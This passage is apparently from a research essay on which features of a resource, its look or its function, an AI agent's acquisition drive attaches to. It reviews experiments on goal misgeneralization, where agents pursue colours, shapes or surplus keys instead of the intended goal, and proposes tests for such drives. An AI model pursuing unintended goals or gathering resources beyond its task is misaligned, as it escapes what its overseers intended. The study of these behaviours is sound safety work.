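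In these models, starvation delayed the deeper feature but did not prevent it, probably because the next variable can't be predicted from punctuation alone, which left some error for the deeper feature to correct. Relying on the look of a gold coin leaves no such error in a town without counterfeits or other currencies. Zhao and Du also found parts that track variables in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and improved the models' accuracy by training those parts directly. So models of this size have the feature, but the experiments did not examine how they learned it.

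In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added an instruction to always speak Spanish to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. In their explanation, the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, which left little pressure to learn it as a general habit. Similarly, an easy feature that already predicts the right answer leaves little pressure to learn another. In a related experiment on misbehaviour, however, some prompts still brought out the trait that the training was supposed to suppress.

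### Encoding a feature and using it

A network *encodes* a feature if a simple classifier can read the feature from the network's internal activity, and *uses* the feature if it affects the network's output. Experiments show that a network often encodes features it doesn't use, although gradient starvation might suggest that such features are never encoded.

The best-known evidence comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background it handled least well. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. For a network trained on images with no mismatches, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks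 could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds had more influence on their predictions.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the last layer, which adds up the features from earlier layers to give an answer, and trained the new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. In their main comparison, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. In classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

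The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have encoded birds before the backgrounds could interfere. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks that hadn't been pretrained. They stacked a simple image of a digit on top of a harder image, and in training each digit always appeared with the same class of harder image. The networks misclassified every test image in the worst mismatched group. The researchers could still read the harder feature from the networks when it was a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was the difference between a car and a truck.

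Hermann and Lampinen report a more discouraging case, in which networks relied on an easily extracted feature with a predictivity of 0.8 rather than one with a predictivity of 0.9 that required combining several inputs. Classifiers could read the harder feature only from networks that used it, and more powerful classifiers did hardly any better. Some of the inputs that made up the harder feature were still readable. An agent might similarly encode that shops exist and that coins change hands without encoding what makes something money.

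Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) narrowed the claim about retraining in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They investigated reports that retraining the last layer helps even when the new data are as imbalanced as the old, varying the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both stages of training. Retraining generally helped only when its data were better balanced than the original data. The benefit therefore comes mostly from examples that separate the two features, which last-layer retraining can exploit with little compute.

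Retraining the last layer may also not fully remove a network's reliance on shortcuts. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that the networks remained susceptible to shortcuts. When Kirichenko and colleagues themselves retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted pictures, its shape bias rose only from 21.4% to 34%, whereas training a whole network on those pictures gives 81%.

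*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) found that simple features can dominate a network's internal activity even after the network has learned to compute complex ones equally well. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that this can mislead researchers who infer what a system computes from its most prominent internal patterns. Finding only a weak representation of role in an agent's internal activity would therefore not show that role is unimportant to the agent.

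The distinction also applies to agents that learn from reward. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent trained to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. Yet 11 of the 128 channels at one stage of the network tracked where the cheese was. The researchers could often send the agent to a different place by changing just one of 32,768 internal values.

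That control was only partial. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese. The agent was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right corner. It also went to the cheese in many mazes without any intervention, so it already used the cheese as a feature some of the time.

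### Consequences for a resource drive

A drive can attach to a resource's role only if the agent encodes that role. An agent trained only in the town of gold coins may not encode it, since recognising gold discs is enough for every errand. The look and the use coincide perfectly there, and the use is much harder to extract. The car-and-truck feature was lost under the same conditions. An agent built on a language model probably encodes role before it receives any reward, because its earlier training included a great deal of text about what money does. Even so, its drive could still attach to the look.

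Before testing the drive itself, testers could let the agent watch shops accept some unfamiliar objects and refuse others, then check whether a simple classifier can tell the two kinds apart from the agent's internal activity. If it cannot, a role-bound drive is much less likely, although a simple classifier could miss a more complex encoding.

If the agent does encode role, a drive bound to appearance may be easy to redirect. A modest amount of training with worthless gold discs and valid blue slips might be enough, while more training with ordinary coins would do little. The drive could also be redirected by accident. If the agent keeps learning after its release and the shops begin to accept blue slips, its everyday errands will include cases where appearance and role differ, and a drive that did not extend to new currencies during testing could begin to do so. The maze results suggest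 that the change might be only partial, because an agent's pursuit of a goal can depend on many parts of the network at once. Redirecting the drive would also leave the agent as acquisitive as before.

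## Which features of a rewarded object do trained agents pursue?

An agent with a drive has to find an object and go to it, whereas a classifier only labels an image. The experiments that come closest to testing what a drive attaches to use agents that learn to reach an object in a maze. Researchers train the agent on one kind of object, then offer it new ones that share only some of the original's features. The objects are not resources, since reaching one ends the episode and the agent cannot use it. But the experiments measure which features of a rewarded object the agent pursues after training.

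### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in randomly generated mazes, each containing a yellow diagonal line. The agent saw the maze as an image and earned reward only by reaching the line. They then tested it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem, which created a cue conflict because the gem had the old goal's colour and the red line had its shape. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there.

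If the designers wanted lines, this is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one. Competence matters because an agent that moves aimlessly reveals nothing about its goals. To distinguish the two cases precisely, Langosco and colleagues compared how well an agent's path could be explained by the pursuit of some reward and by an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for a path that got stuck. This calculation is impractical in larger environments, so in the mazes they inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

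They expected agents to learn substitute goals that accompany reward in training and are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they involve simpler features or because the agent meets them more often. Other agents in the same paper ran past a coin to the end of the level, or collected more keys than they could use. Colour seems to fit the expectation well, though ease of learning turned out to be an incomplete explanation. Colour is present in every pixel of the object, while the agent has to work out shape from how the pixels are arranged.

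### Red, green and blue

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the experiment and found a weakness in it. The mazes were up to 25 squares wide, and the program shrank each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent received it. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line vanished completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The 89% is weaker evidence of a preference than it looks because the agent often could not see the line.

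The researchers built a simpler maze, always five squares wide and without dead ends, in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random needed about 96, so they could tell from an episode's length whether an agent was still competent. Because the maze was so small, an agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

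The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line mostly chose the yellow gem over a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the researchers made the line green, many of the same agents chose the line. Taken at face value, these agents switched from preferring colour to preferring shape when the line changed from red to green.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek base their explanation on how a computer stores an image. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, for the same reward. A green line looks exactly like the yellow one to an agent that uses only the green channel. The yellow gem also appears in that channel, though with the wrong shape, and a red line does not appear at all. Such an agent should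 choose the green line over the yellow gem, and the yellow gem over the red line. An agent that uses only the red channel should make the opposite choice in both tests.

The red and green lines had produced different results because the background textures were spread unevenly across the three channels. The researchers replaced the textures with plain black and trained another 100 agents, and the results for red and green became much more similar. When they offered these agents a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

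If the choice of channel explains the original result, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a regression across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a clear but incomplete relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

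The single-channel explanation fits another batch of agents badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red channel carries information about the goal. They then offered the agents a yellow line, which looks identical to the old goal in the red channel, and a red gem, which does not. The agents should have favoured the line, but they split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why. The use of single channels therefore explains only part of the agents' apparent preference for colour.

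### The same training with a different seed

The 100 agents in each batch had the same reward, kind of goal and training procedure. They differed only in the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and, in this case, which mazes it trains on. Yet some agents reliably went for the green line and others for the yellow gem, without either group losing competence. Reward in training could not have separated the two groups, because both reached the yellow line equally well.

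To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each with 11 different pairs of objects. A single agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, yet was fully competent. Two others showed no preference between white and yellow lines, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. One agent did worse than chance when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but readily pursued purple ones.

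Such exceptions are hard to find by testing. If a behaviour appears in one training run out of 500, someone who repeats the training 100 times has only about an 18% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance would require about 1,500 runs, which is feasible when a run takes 40 minutes but not for a large model.

Classifiers also vary in this way. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ImageNet networks match a picture of an unfamiliar object to an object of the same shape or one of the same colour. One network chose the shape match 68% of the time on a set of photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of the time on a set from the web. The strength of the shape preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, although their classification accuracy was nearly the same. It also fluctuated during training.

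So testing one agent does not establish what the next agent's resource drive will attach to. If a company retrains its agent in the town of gold coins with a new random seed, the new agent could earn the same reward on its errands but respond to a different feature of the coins.

### The preferences of 298 agents

Brown and Young (2026) later varied the training itself in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes eight squares wide to reach an object with a fixed colour (red, blue or black) and a fixed shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object.

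Twelve agents each trained on a different one of the 12 possible goals. Copies of these then trained on a second goal, which gave 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that did not affect reward, for a total of 298. For the test, the researchers added green and two new shapes, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent faced each pair 100 times, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

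Nothing in training rewarded the agents for having consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, but they turned out to have them. Brown and Young used Elo scores, the rating system from chess, which gives each object a number and predicts each choice from the difference between two numbers:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs identified the preferred object in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. Agents therefore rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. This consistency doesn't require a sophisticated goal, since an agent that simply moved towards the most red on the screen would also rank the objects consistently.

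The researchers also scored reaching neither object as zero, so a negative score means that the agent usually leaves that object alone. Most objects had negative scores, so the agents were selective about what they pursued. On average, agents trained on a wider variety of features pursued more objects.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, which makes sense because the maze walls were also black. But the balance depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses over red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

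Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still had a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds, along with a new preference for crosses. Two-stage agents generally showed the same pattern. If resource drives behave this way, an agent that trains first in the town of gold coins and later in a town that uses something else may keep gathering gold coins, even though the second stage never rewarded it for doing so.

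The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. After training on red diamonds and then on red crosses, an agent valued red more than before and cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. Pursuing red was already enough to get the agent to the new goal, so crosses gained little value. Brown and Young compare this effect to gradient starvation. Some agents switched goals without the usual temporary drop in reward, because they already pursued one of the new goal's features. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably, but only if the goals shared a feature.

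### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict each agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the real network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how reward would change those numbers.

Each object x is a list of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for the two features it has and 0 for the rest. Its value is:

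V(x) = x · S w

Here w is the list of ten numbers that change in training. S is the *saliency matrix*, a fixed table which the researchers fitted once for all the agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how much training on one feature spills over to another. An object's value comes out as the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The predicted choice between objects a and b is:

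P(a) = e^V(a) / (e^V(a) + e^V(b) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object. The simulation raises the probability of reaching the training goal by changing w in small steps, just as the policy gradient changes the weights of a real agent. A term with strength τ rewards randomness, which stops the values from growing without limit. When no other object was present in training, the simulation settles where the goal's value equals 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives the goal a value of 1.43 and a predicted 81% chance of being reached.

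Training on a goal g also gives value to other objects. If all values start at zero, the value of another object x afterwards is:

V(x) = (1/τ) · (x · M g) / (g · M g), where M = S Sᵀ

The fraction measures how similar x is to g for this kind of agent. The diagonal of the table M shows how strongly each feature drives generalisation: 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for plus and for ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Shapes score higher than colours on average, but blue and red both score higher than diamond. By this formula, redness accounts for 33% of a red cross's value and 56% of a red diamond's, which is consistent with the two agents' different preferences.

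The model also reproduces the blocking of new features. Suppose an agent trains on red diamonds first. A red cross then already has a value of 0.60 because it is red, and training on red crosses only has to add the remaining 0.83. The gain is split between red and cross, and the outcome differs sharply from training on red crosses alone:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
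| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 |

Both agents give the red cross the same total value, and under the model they would reach it equally well. They would behave very differently if someone offered them a red plus and a blue cross.

The researchers scored fit with KL divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones, with 0 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. No model that adds up separate feature values could score better than 0.125, even if fitted directly to each agent's choices. The model thus closes about 89% of the gap between equal probabilities and that limit. It scored almost as well, 0.153, on held-out training histories, and it identified the preferred object in 88% of clear cases. That figure falls to 79% without the trials in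 which the agent reached neither object, so part of the model's success comes from predicting when an agent will reach neither.

Simpler versions of the model show which of its parts matter. A version that considered only the latest goal did much worse than the full model, scoring 0.204, and one without the spillover between features scored 0.177. Ignoring the order of the two stages hardly mattered, giving a score of 0.153. The effects of order are real, but either they explain little of the overall variation or the model does not yet capture them well.

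Every agent used the same design, algorithm and type of maze, and trained for at most two stages. Each training history had only one seed. Chance differences will partly average out in the general patterns across the 298 agents, but the study cannot show how much two agents with the same history would differ. The maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that they could differ a lot. The model also assumes that an object's value is a simple sum over its features. Money may not work like that, since one wrong number can make a banknote worthless.

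### Colours and shapes that never earned reward

No agent in Brown and Young's study earned reward for reaching a green object, a circle or a hollow diamond. The agents' scores for these objects are the closest existing thing to a measurement of how an agent responds to a new currency. The circle and the hollow diamond were completely new to all 298 agents, but green was not, because it appeared on some of the irrelevant objects.

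The fitted table gives green a strength of 2.75, the circle 2.77 and the hollow diamond 1.45. All three strengths are lower than those of every feature that agents trained on, except black. A feature's strength describes how well it would carry over if an agent trained on it. No agent trained on these three, so the data constrain their strengths only indirectly. The spillover from familiar features is more informative. The table below applies the similarity formula to two agents and gives each object's value as a share of the training goal's value.

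| Test object | Trained on red cross | Trained on red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Old shape in green | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Red circle | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Red hollow diamond | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Green circle | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Green hollow diamond | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Objects that are new in one respect keep between a quarter and three quarters of the value, while those new in both keep almost none. The formula slightly overestimates these values because it leaves out the fitted starting values, which are below zero. With those included, the model gives an agent trained on red crosses a 70% chance of going to a lone green cross and a 13% chance of going to a lone green circle.

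The agent trained on red diamonds illustrates that the agents' preferences followed how similar the shapes looked, rather than whether they shared a name. Of all the pairs of different features in the table, circle and diamond have the strongest positive link (1.28). At 16 pixels across, a filled diamond is a blob much like a filled circle. The hollow diamond has practically no link to the diamond (−0.003) but is linked to the ring (0.73), because at that size it is an outline much like a ring.

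This supports the prediction that an appearance-bound drive would ignore a wholly unfamiliar currency, and suggests that the drive would partly extend to a currency that partly resembled the old one. The resemblance has to be in the agent's input, and it may not be the one testers notice. Because the objects in the mazes had no function, the results cannot show whether an agent would pursue an unfamiliar object that served the same function as the old one.

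A low score can also have more than one cause. Some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on red lines actively avoided blue and green ones, perhaps because they mistook them for walls. An agent that walks past a blue paper slip may be indifferent to it or may have mistaken it for an obstacle, and testers could not tell which from its choices alone. They would need to check separately that the agent can still navigate when the slips are present.

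### Colour against shape

The maze studies seem to contradict each other. Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued colour, while Brown and Young's mostly pursued shape. Brown and Young attribute their result to the convolutional design of their networks, citing Ritter and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' agents were also convolutional networks trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm.

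An older experiment shows that the same design can lead agents to favour either colour or shape. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) put an agent in a simulated room with two objects, gave it a one-word instruction, and rewarded it for bumping into the right object. Some words named colours and others named shapes. A nonsense word such as "dax" was always paired with one particular object, for example a black pencil, so it could have meant either the colour or the shape. The test offered a pencil in a new colour and a black object of a new shape.

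Agents that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words took "dax" to mean the colour. Agents that had learned only colour words did so even more strongly. Agents clearly preferred shape only when they had learned 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that agents favour colour after balanced training because they receive it directly in the pixel values. They also argue that ImageNet networks prefer shape because the data contain many more categories based on shape than on colour, not because of the convolutional design.

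The two maze studies differ in several ways that could produce opposite results. In the original yellow-line experiment, objects were often only one to four pixels, too small to have a recognisable shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, every object filled a square 16 pixels wide. Yellow uses two colour channels, so a test object can match it in only one of them, whereas red and blue use one each. A third of Brown and Young's first goals were black like the walls, so colour did little to help agents find them.

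The earlier study's result also comes from one pair of objects, the yellow gem and the red line, while the later study's advantage for shape is an average over many pairs, with exceptions such as the red diamond. Nobody has tested one study's objects in the other's mazes, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

A forecast based on a general bias would therefore have failed in at least one of these mazes. The rule that networks choose by colour is wrong for most of Brown and Young's agents, and the rule that convolutional networks choose by shape is wrong for the yellow gem. Measurements of how strongly each feature affected a particular kind of agent did predict the preferences of new agents of the same kind with different training histories. This is good evidence that attachment has a regular structure, at least on average over many training runs.

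To predict whether an agent trained in the town of gold coins will pursue silver coins or gold-coloured paper, testers would have to train several agents of the same design on different kinds of money, with several seeds for each kind. They would then have to measure how much of the attachment carries over to each new kind. They would also have to present the money exactly as the final agent will receive it. An agent that reads account balances in a text file receives no colour information, so attachment strengths measured on pictures of coins would not help predict its behaviour.

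## Is a resource's role the counterpart of an object's shape?

The prediction that a drive would follow the appearance of money gets much of its plausibility from studies of whether image networks classify objects by texture or by shape. A network that labels a cat with elephant skin as an elephant seems to judge only the surface, while one that uses the outline seems closer to recognizing what the object is. It is therefore natural to compare texture to a resource's appearance and shape to its role.

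An object's shape is part of its appearance, so it is not the counterpart of a resource's role. An outline is in the pixels just as fur is, and a network that recognises a gold coin by its roundness has learned nothing about what the coin buys. Cue-conflict pictures test one visual feature against another, as did the mazes with lines, gems and crosses. Even if the newest models turned out to favour shape as strongly as people do, that would be no reason to expect a drive in them to attach to a blue paper slip because of what it buys. The texture bias of older networks is likewise no evidence that a drive would respond to a resource's look rather than its use.

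Networks rely on features that predict the right answer and are easy to extract, and this more general finding does carry over. An agent that watches a screen can see a coin's colour and outline at once, but to learn the coin's use, the network has to connect several moments, in which someone hands over a coin and a shopkeeper hands back bread. Role is therefore probably harder to extract than shape. This is a better reason than the texture experiments to expect drives that attach to appearance, but it depends on how the agent receives information about what things do.

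### Knives and banknotes

An object's shape sometimes nearly determines its role. An object with a thin, hard edge will cut regardless of what anyone thinks of it, so an agent that wanted knives for their shape would also want most unfamiliar knives that work.

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle explains that money does its job only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status, whereas a pocket knife or a shoe does its job because of its physical structure. He calls this kind of function a *status function*, with the general form "X counts as Y in context C", as when printed paper counts as twenty euros in Italy. In a passage quoted in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange between Searle and the philosopher Barry Smith, Searle describes a twenty-dollar bill as "a standing possibility of paying for something". Nobody can see that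 possibility by inspecting the bill. Larue (2022), in *John Searle’s ontology of money, and its critics*, gives the example of a dog that looks at a dollar bill and sees only paper and ink.

The things that societies have used as money also share no outline or texture that sets them apart from everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018) gives cattle, grain, clamshells and precious metals as examples.

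Philosophers disagree about whether acceptance makes something money. A rival view holds that a thing is money because it works as money, by sparing people the trouble of finding a trading partner who has what they want and wants what they have. The two views can classify the same asset differently. Larue describes critics of Searle who deny that Bitcoin is money because most people trade it as an investment, and replies that people speculate in dollars too. Testers can avoid this dispute by asking a narrower question, such as whether the holder of an object can exchange it for goods in this environment.

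The "in context C" part of Searle's formula matters more for an agent. The same gold disc could buy bread in one town and nothing in the next. A drive can respond to this difference only if the agent's current or earlier input shows which town it is in or how the shops there behave. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents could not have used earlier input, because their networks had no memory and chose each move from the current screen alone. Training could shape how such an agent treated familiar objects, but after training, seeing an unfamiliar object open a door could not have changed how the agent treated that object a moment later. An agent like this can't acquire a role-bound interest in a new resource unless the screen shows what the resource does.

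### What different agents can read directly

What counts as appearance differs from one agent to the next.

| Agent's input | Appearance of money | Possible evidence of its role |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or game screen | Colour, outline, position | Earlier scenes in which someone pays, if the agent has a memory |
| Written text | "dollar", "USD", "$" | Phrases such as "buys" or "is worth" |
| Data records | A field labelled "balance", a currency code | A log of payments that went through or failed |

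The prediction that an appearance-bound drive would ignore new currencies is weaker when the agent encounters them in text. Suppose a company invents a unit called the tarn and sends its agent this notice: "Your balance is 40 tarns. One tarn buys an hour of computing time." The only new word is "tarn". If training has left the agent with a drive that responds to the words "balance" and "buys", the drive will extend to tarns on first reading, without any grasp of what makes them useful. (The agent might also want tarns for a separate reason, because it can change them for dollars.) A blue paper slip in the imaginary town has no comparable feature in common with a gold coin. In Brown and Young's mazes, objects that shared one feature with the old goal often kept a good part of its value, and the tarn notice shares several features with notices about dollars.

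An agent that gathers tarns has therefore not shown that its drive is role-bound. Decoys are more informative in text. Suppose the notice reads, "Your balance is 40 tarns. Since Monday a tarn no longer buys anything." A drive that responds to familiar words like "balance" and "buys" would still favour tarns, while a role-bound drive would not, provided the agent understood the notice. Testers could also describe a working currency without the usual vocabulary, such as with a log in which one party gives up three tarns and the cluster then runs for three hours.

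Data records raise a different difficulty, because most money now exists only as records. Searle points out that a bank has no drawer holding a customer's money, and that changes in the amount consist entirely of changes in the bank's records. For an agent that works with account data, the look of money is still distinct from the money itself, because a copied record can look the same and be worthless. As Larue notes in discussing Searle's critics, a hundred copies of a bank record do not multiply the deposit by a hundred. A live ledger and last month's backup may both contain the entry "balance: 5000", but only the ledger entry can be used to pay a bill. An agent that knew this and still worked to raise the number in the backup would have a drive bound to the look of the entry.

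### The finance neuron in CLIP

A network can also have a feature for money that corresponds neither to a particular look nor to a use. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, in CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. They found many that responded to a subject in several forms, such as photographs, drawings and written words. OpenAI's summary, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a "finance neuron" that responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

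The neuron for piggy banks also responded to a row of dollar signs, which looks almost nothing like a china pig, so it evidently responded to more than one look. It did not track the role of money either, since nobody can pay with a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the neuron also responded to the words "price" and "cheap". The researchers compare such neurons to topic features, which respond to things that people tend to mention together. They avoided the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into the neurons.

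The same researchers also tested how far written symbols could override the picture. They printed "$$$" in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% of the pixels on average. A simple classifier built on CLIP's features then labelled 36.4% of the photographs as piggy banks. When the printed word was "trash", it labelled 95.4% of them as waste containers. These figures exclude photographs that already had the false label before the change.

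A drive attached to a topic feature would extend to different things than a drive bound to appearance or role. It might extend to an unfamiliar banknote photographed on a bank counter, because the scene belongs to the topic, and to price tags and advertisements for savings accounts. Testers who offered only gold discs and blue slips could miss this pattern. The neuron is evidence that a network can have such a feature, but CLIP takes no actions and has no drives, so we can't tell from it whether reward would attach a drive to one.

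Newer vision-language models have a weakness similar to CLIP's. *QuISE* (2026) describes their tendency to treat text in an image as evidence of what the image shows. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced the effect of written text in CLIP to particular attention heads (components that move information between parts of the image) in the later layers of its vision networks. Switching off some of these heads raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by up to 22.06% and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. If an agent with a drive for money used such a network to see, testers could switch off the same heads and measure how much of the drive depended on written signs.

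### Keys and chests

The experiments closest to a resource drive take a resource that was useful in training and make it useless. Langosco and colleagues built a maze game with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by reaching it, each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns reward. The program's rules give the key its role, so unlike a knife's use, that role doesn't depend on the object's shape. The designers could have drawn the key as a banana and it would have opened the same chests.

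The number of chests that an agent can open has a simple limit:

chests opened ≤ min(keys collected, chests in the maze)

In training there were twice as many chests as keys. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so an agent that wants all the keys does as well as one that wants only the keys it can use. The test reversed the ratio. With 10 keys and 5 chests, five of the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

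Collecting the extra keys lowered the agent's reward only slightly, because the training algorithm discounted future reward by just 0.1% per step. A detour of 50 steps would lower the value of each remaining chest by about 5%. More importantly, the training mazes never contained surplus keys, so the agent had no chance to learn to leave them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the comparison explicit in its own version of the game by defining a second goal that rewards keys as well as chests. In mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent pursuing either goal would eventually collect the keys and open chests, although the second goal gives it a reason to fetch keys earlier than necessary. In mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent pursuing the second goal would usually make long detours for keys it could not use.

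The surplus keys are good evidence that gathering can continue after it stops serving the task, as it would with a drive. They are much weaker evidence about what such a drive attaches to, because a surplus key would still open a chest if there were one left. An agent drawn to the look of keys would collect it, but so would an agent that is drawn to anything that can open chests and can't keep count. A worthless gold disc is a better decoy because it does not work at all.

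The agent's response to the game's key display does bear on attachment. The display shows the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally the agent seemed to be distracted by these pictures and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving chests unopened. The pictures look like keys but can't open anything, so they are true decoys. But Langosco and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour, and the agent may simply have failed to distinguish the display from the maze. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent probably seldom carried many keys at once and had little experience of a full display.

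### A language model and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a text-based agent. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model, and did not train it on the task. At each step, the model received the whole maze as a grid of symbols (A for the agent, G for the goal, K for a key and D for a locked door) and replied with a direction. They instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

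When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key in place. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key.

Despite that second figure, moves that were both wrong and towards the key made up only about 2% of the total, because on average 97.2% of the agent's moves were optimal. The figure also needs a baseline, and Arghal and colleagues do not report what share to expect from an agent that ignores the key. On an open grid, up to half of an agent's random steps would bring it closer to the key, and if the key lies on the far side of the agent from the goal, nearly any wrong move will approach it. They also do not report how many of the pickups happened on a shortest route.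 The 17% suggests some attraction, but in the other 83% of runs the agent did not pick up the key.

They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the task. The instructions could explain the behavior more simply. They describe K as a key that can unlock doors, explain how to pick it up, and include a sample grid with both a key and a door. So the model read a lot about fetching keys just before it moved, and it ran at a low reasoning-effort setting. Testers could separate the two explanations by removing these lines when there is no door. They could also give the same description to a letter and a made-up name with no connection to games.

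A third type of maze had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as a bias towards the route with the key. With 100 runs, a result this far from 50% is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent might favour that route even without the key, for instance if it tends to go right before it goes down. The researchers had a suitable control, the same mazes without the key, but they do not report how often the agent took that route in them.

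The comparisons they do report are inconclusive:

| | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |

With the key, the success rate was 4 percentage points lower and the share of optimal moves was slightly higher. With about 100 runs in each group, chance alone would typically produce a larger gap in the success rate, around 6 points.

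Arghal and colleagues also measured the overlap between each run with the key and its partner without the key, dividing the number of squares that both runs visited by the number that either visited. The average was 65.6%, which they describe as low and attribute to the key. However, an agent that ignored the key could produce a similar average. Suppose that the two routes overlap by 30% and that the agent picks one at random each time. Two runs would then match completely half the time and overlap by 30% the other half, for an average of 65%. To tell whether the key lowered the overlap, they would also need to measure it between pairs of runs on the same maze without a key.

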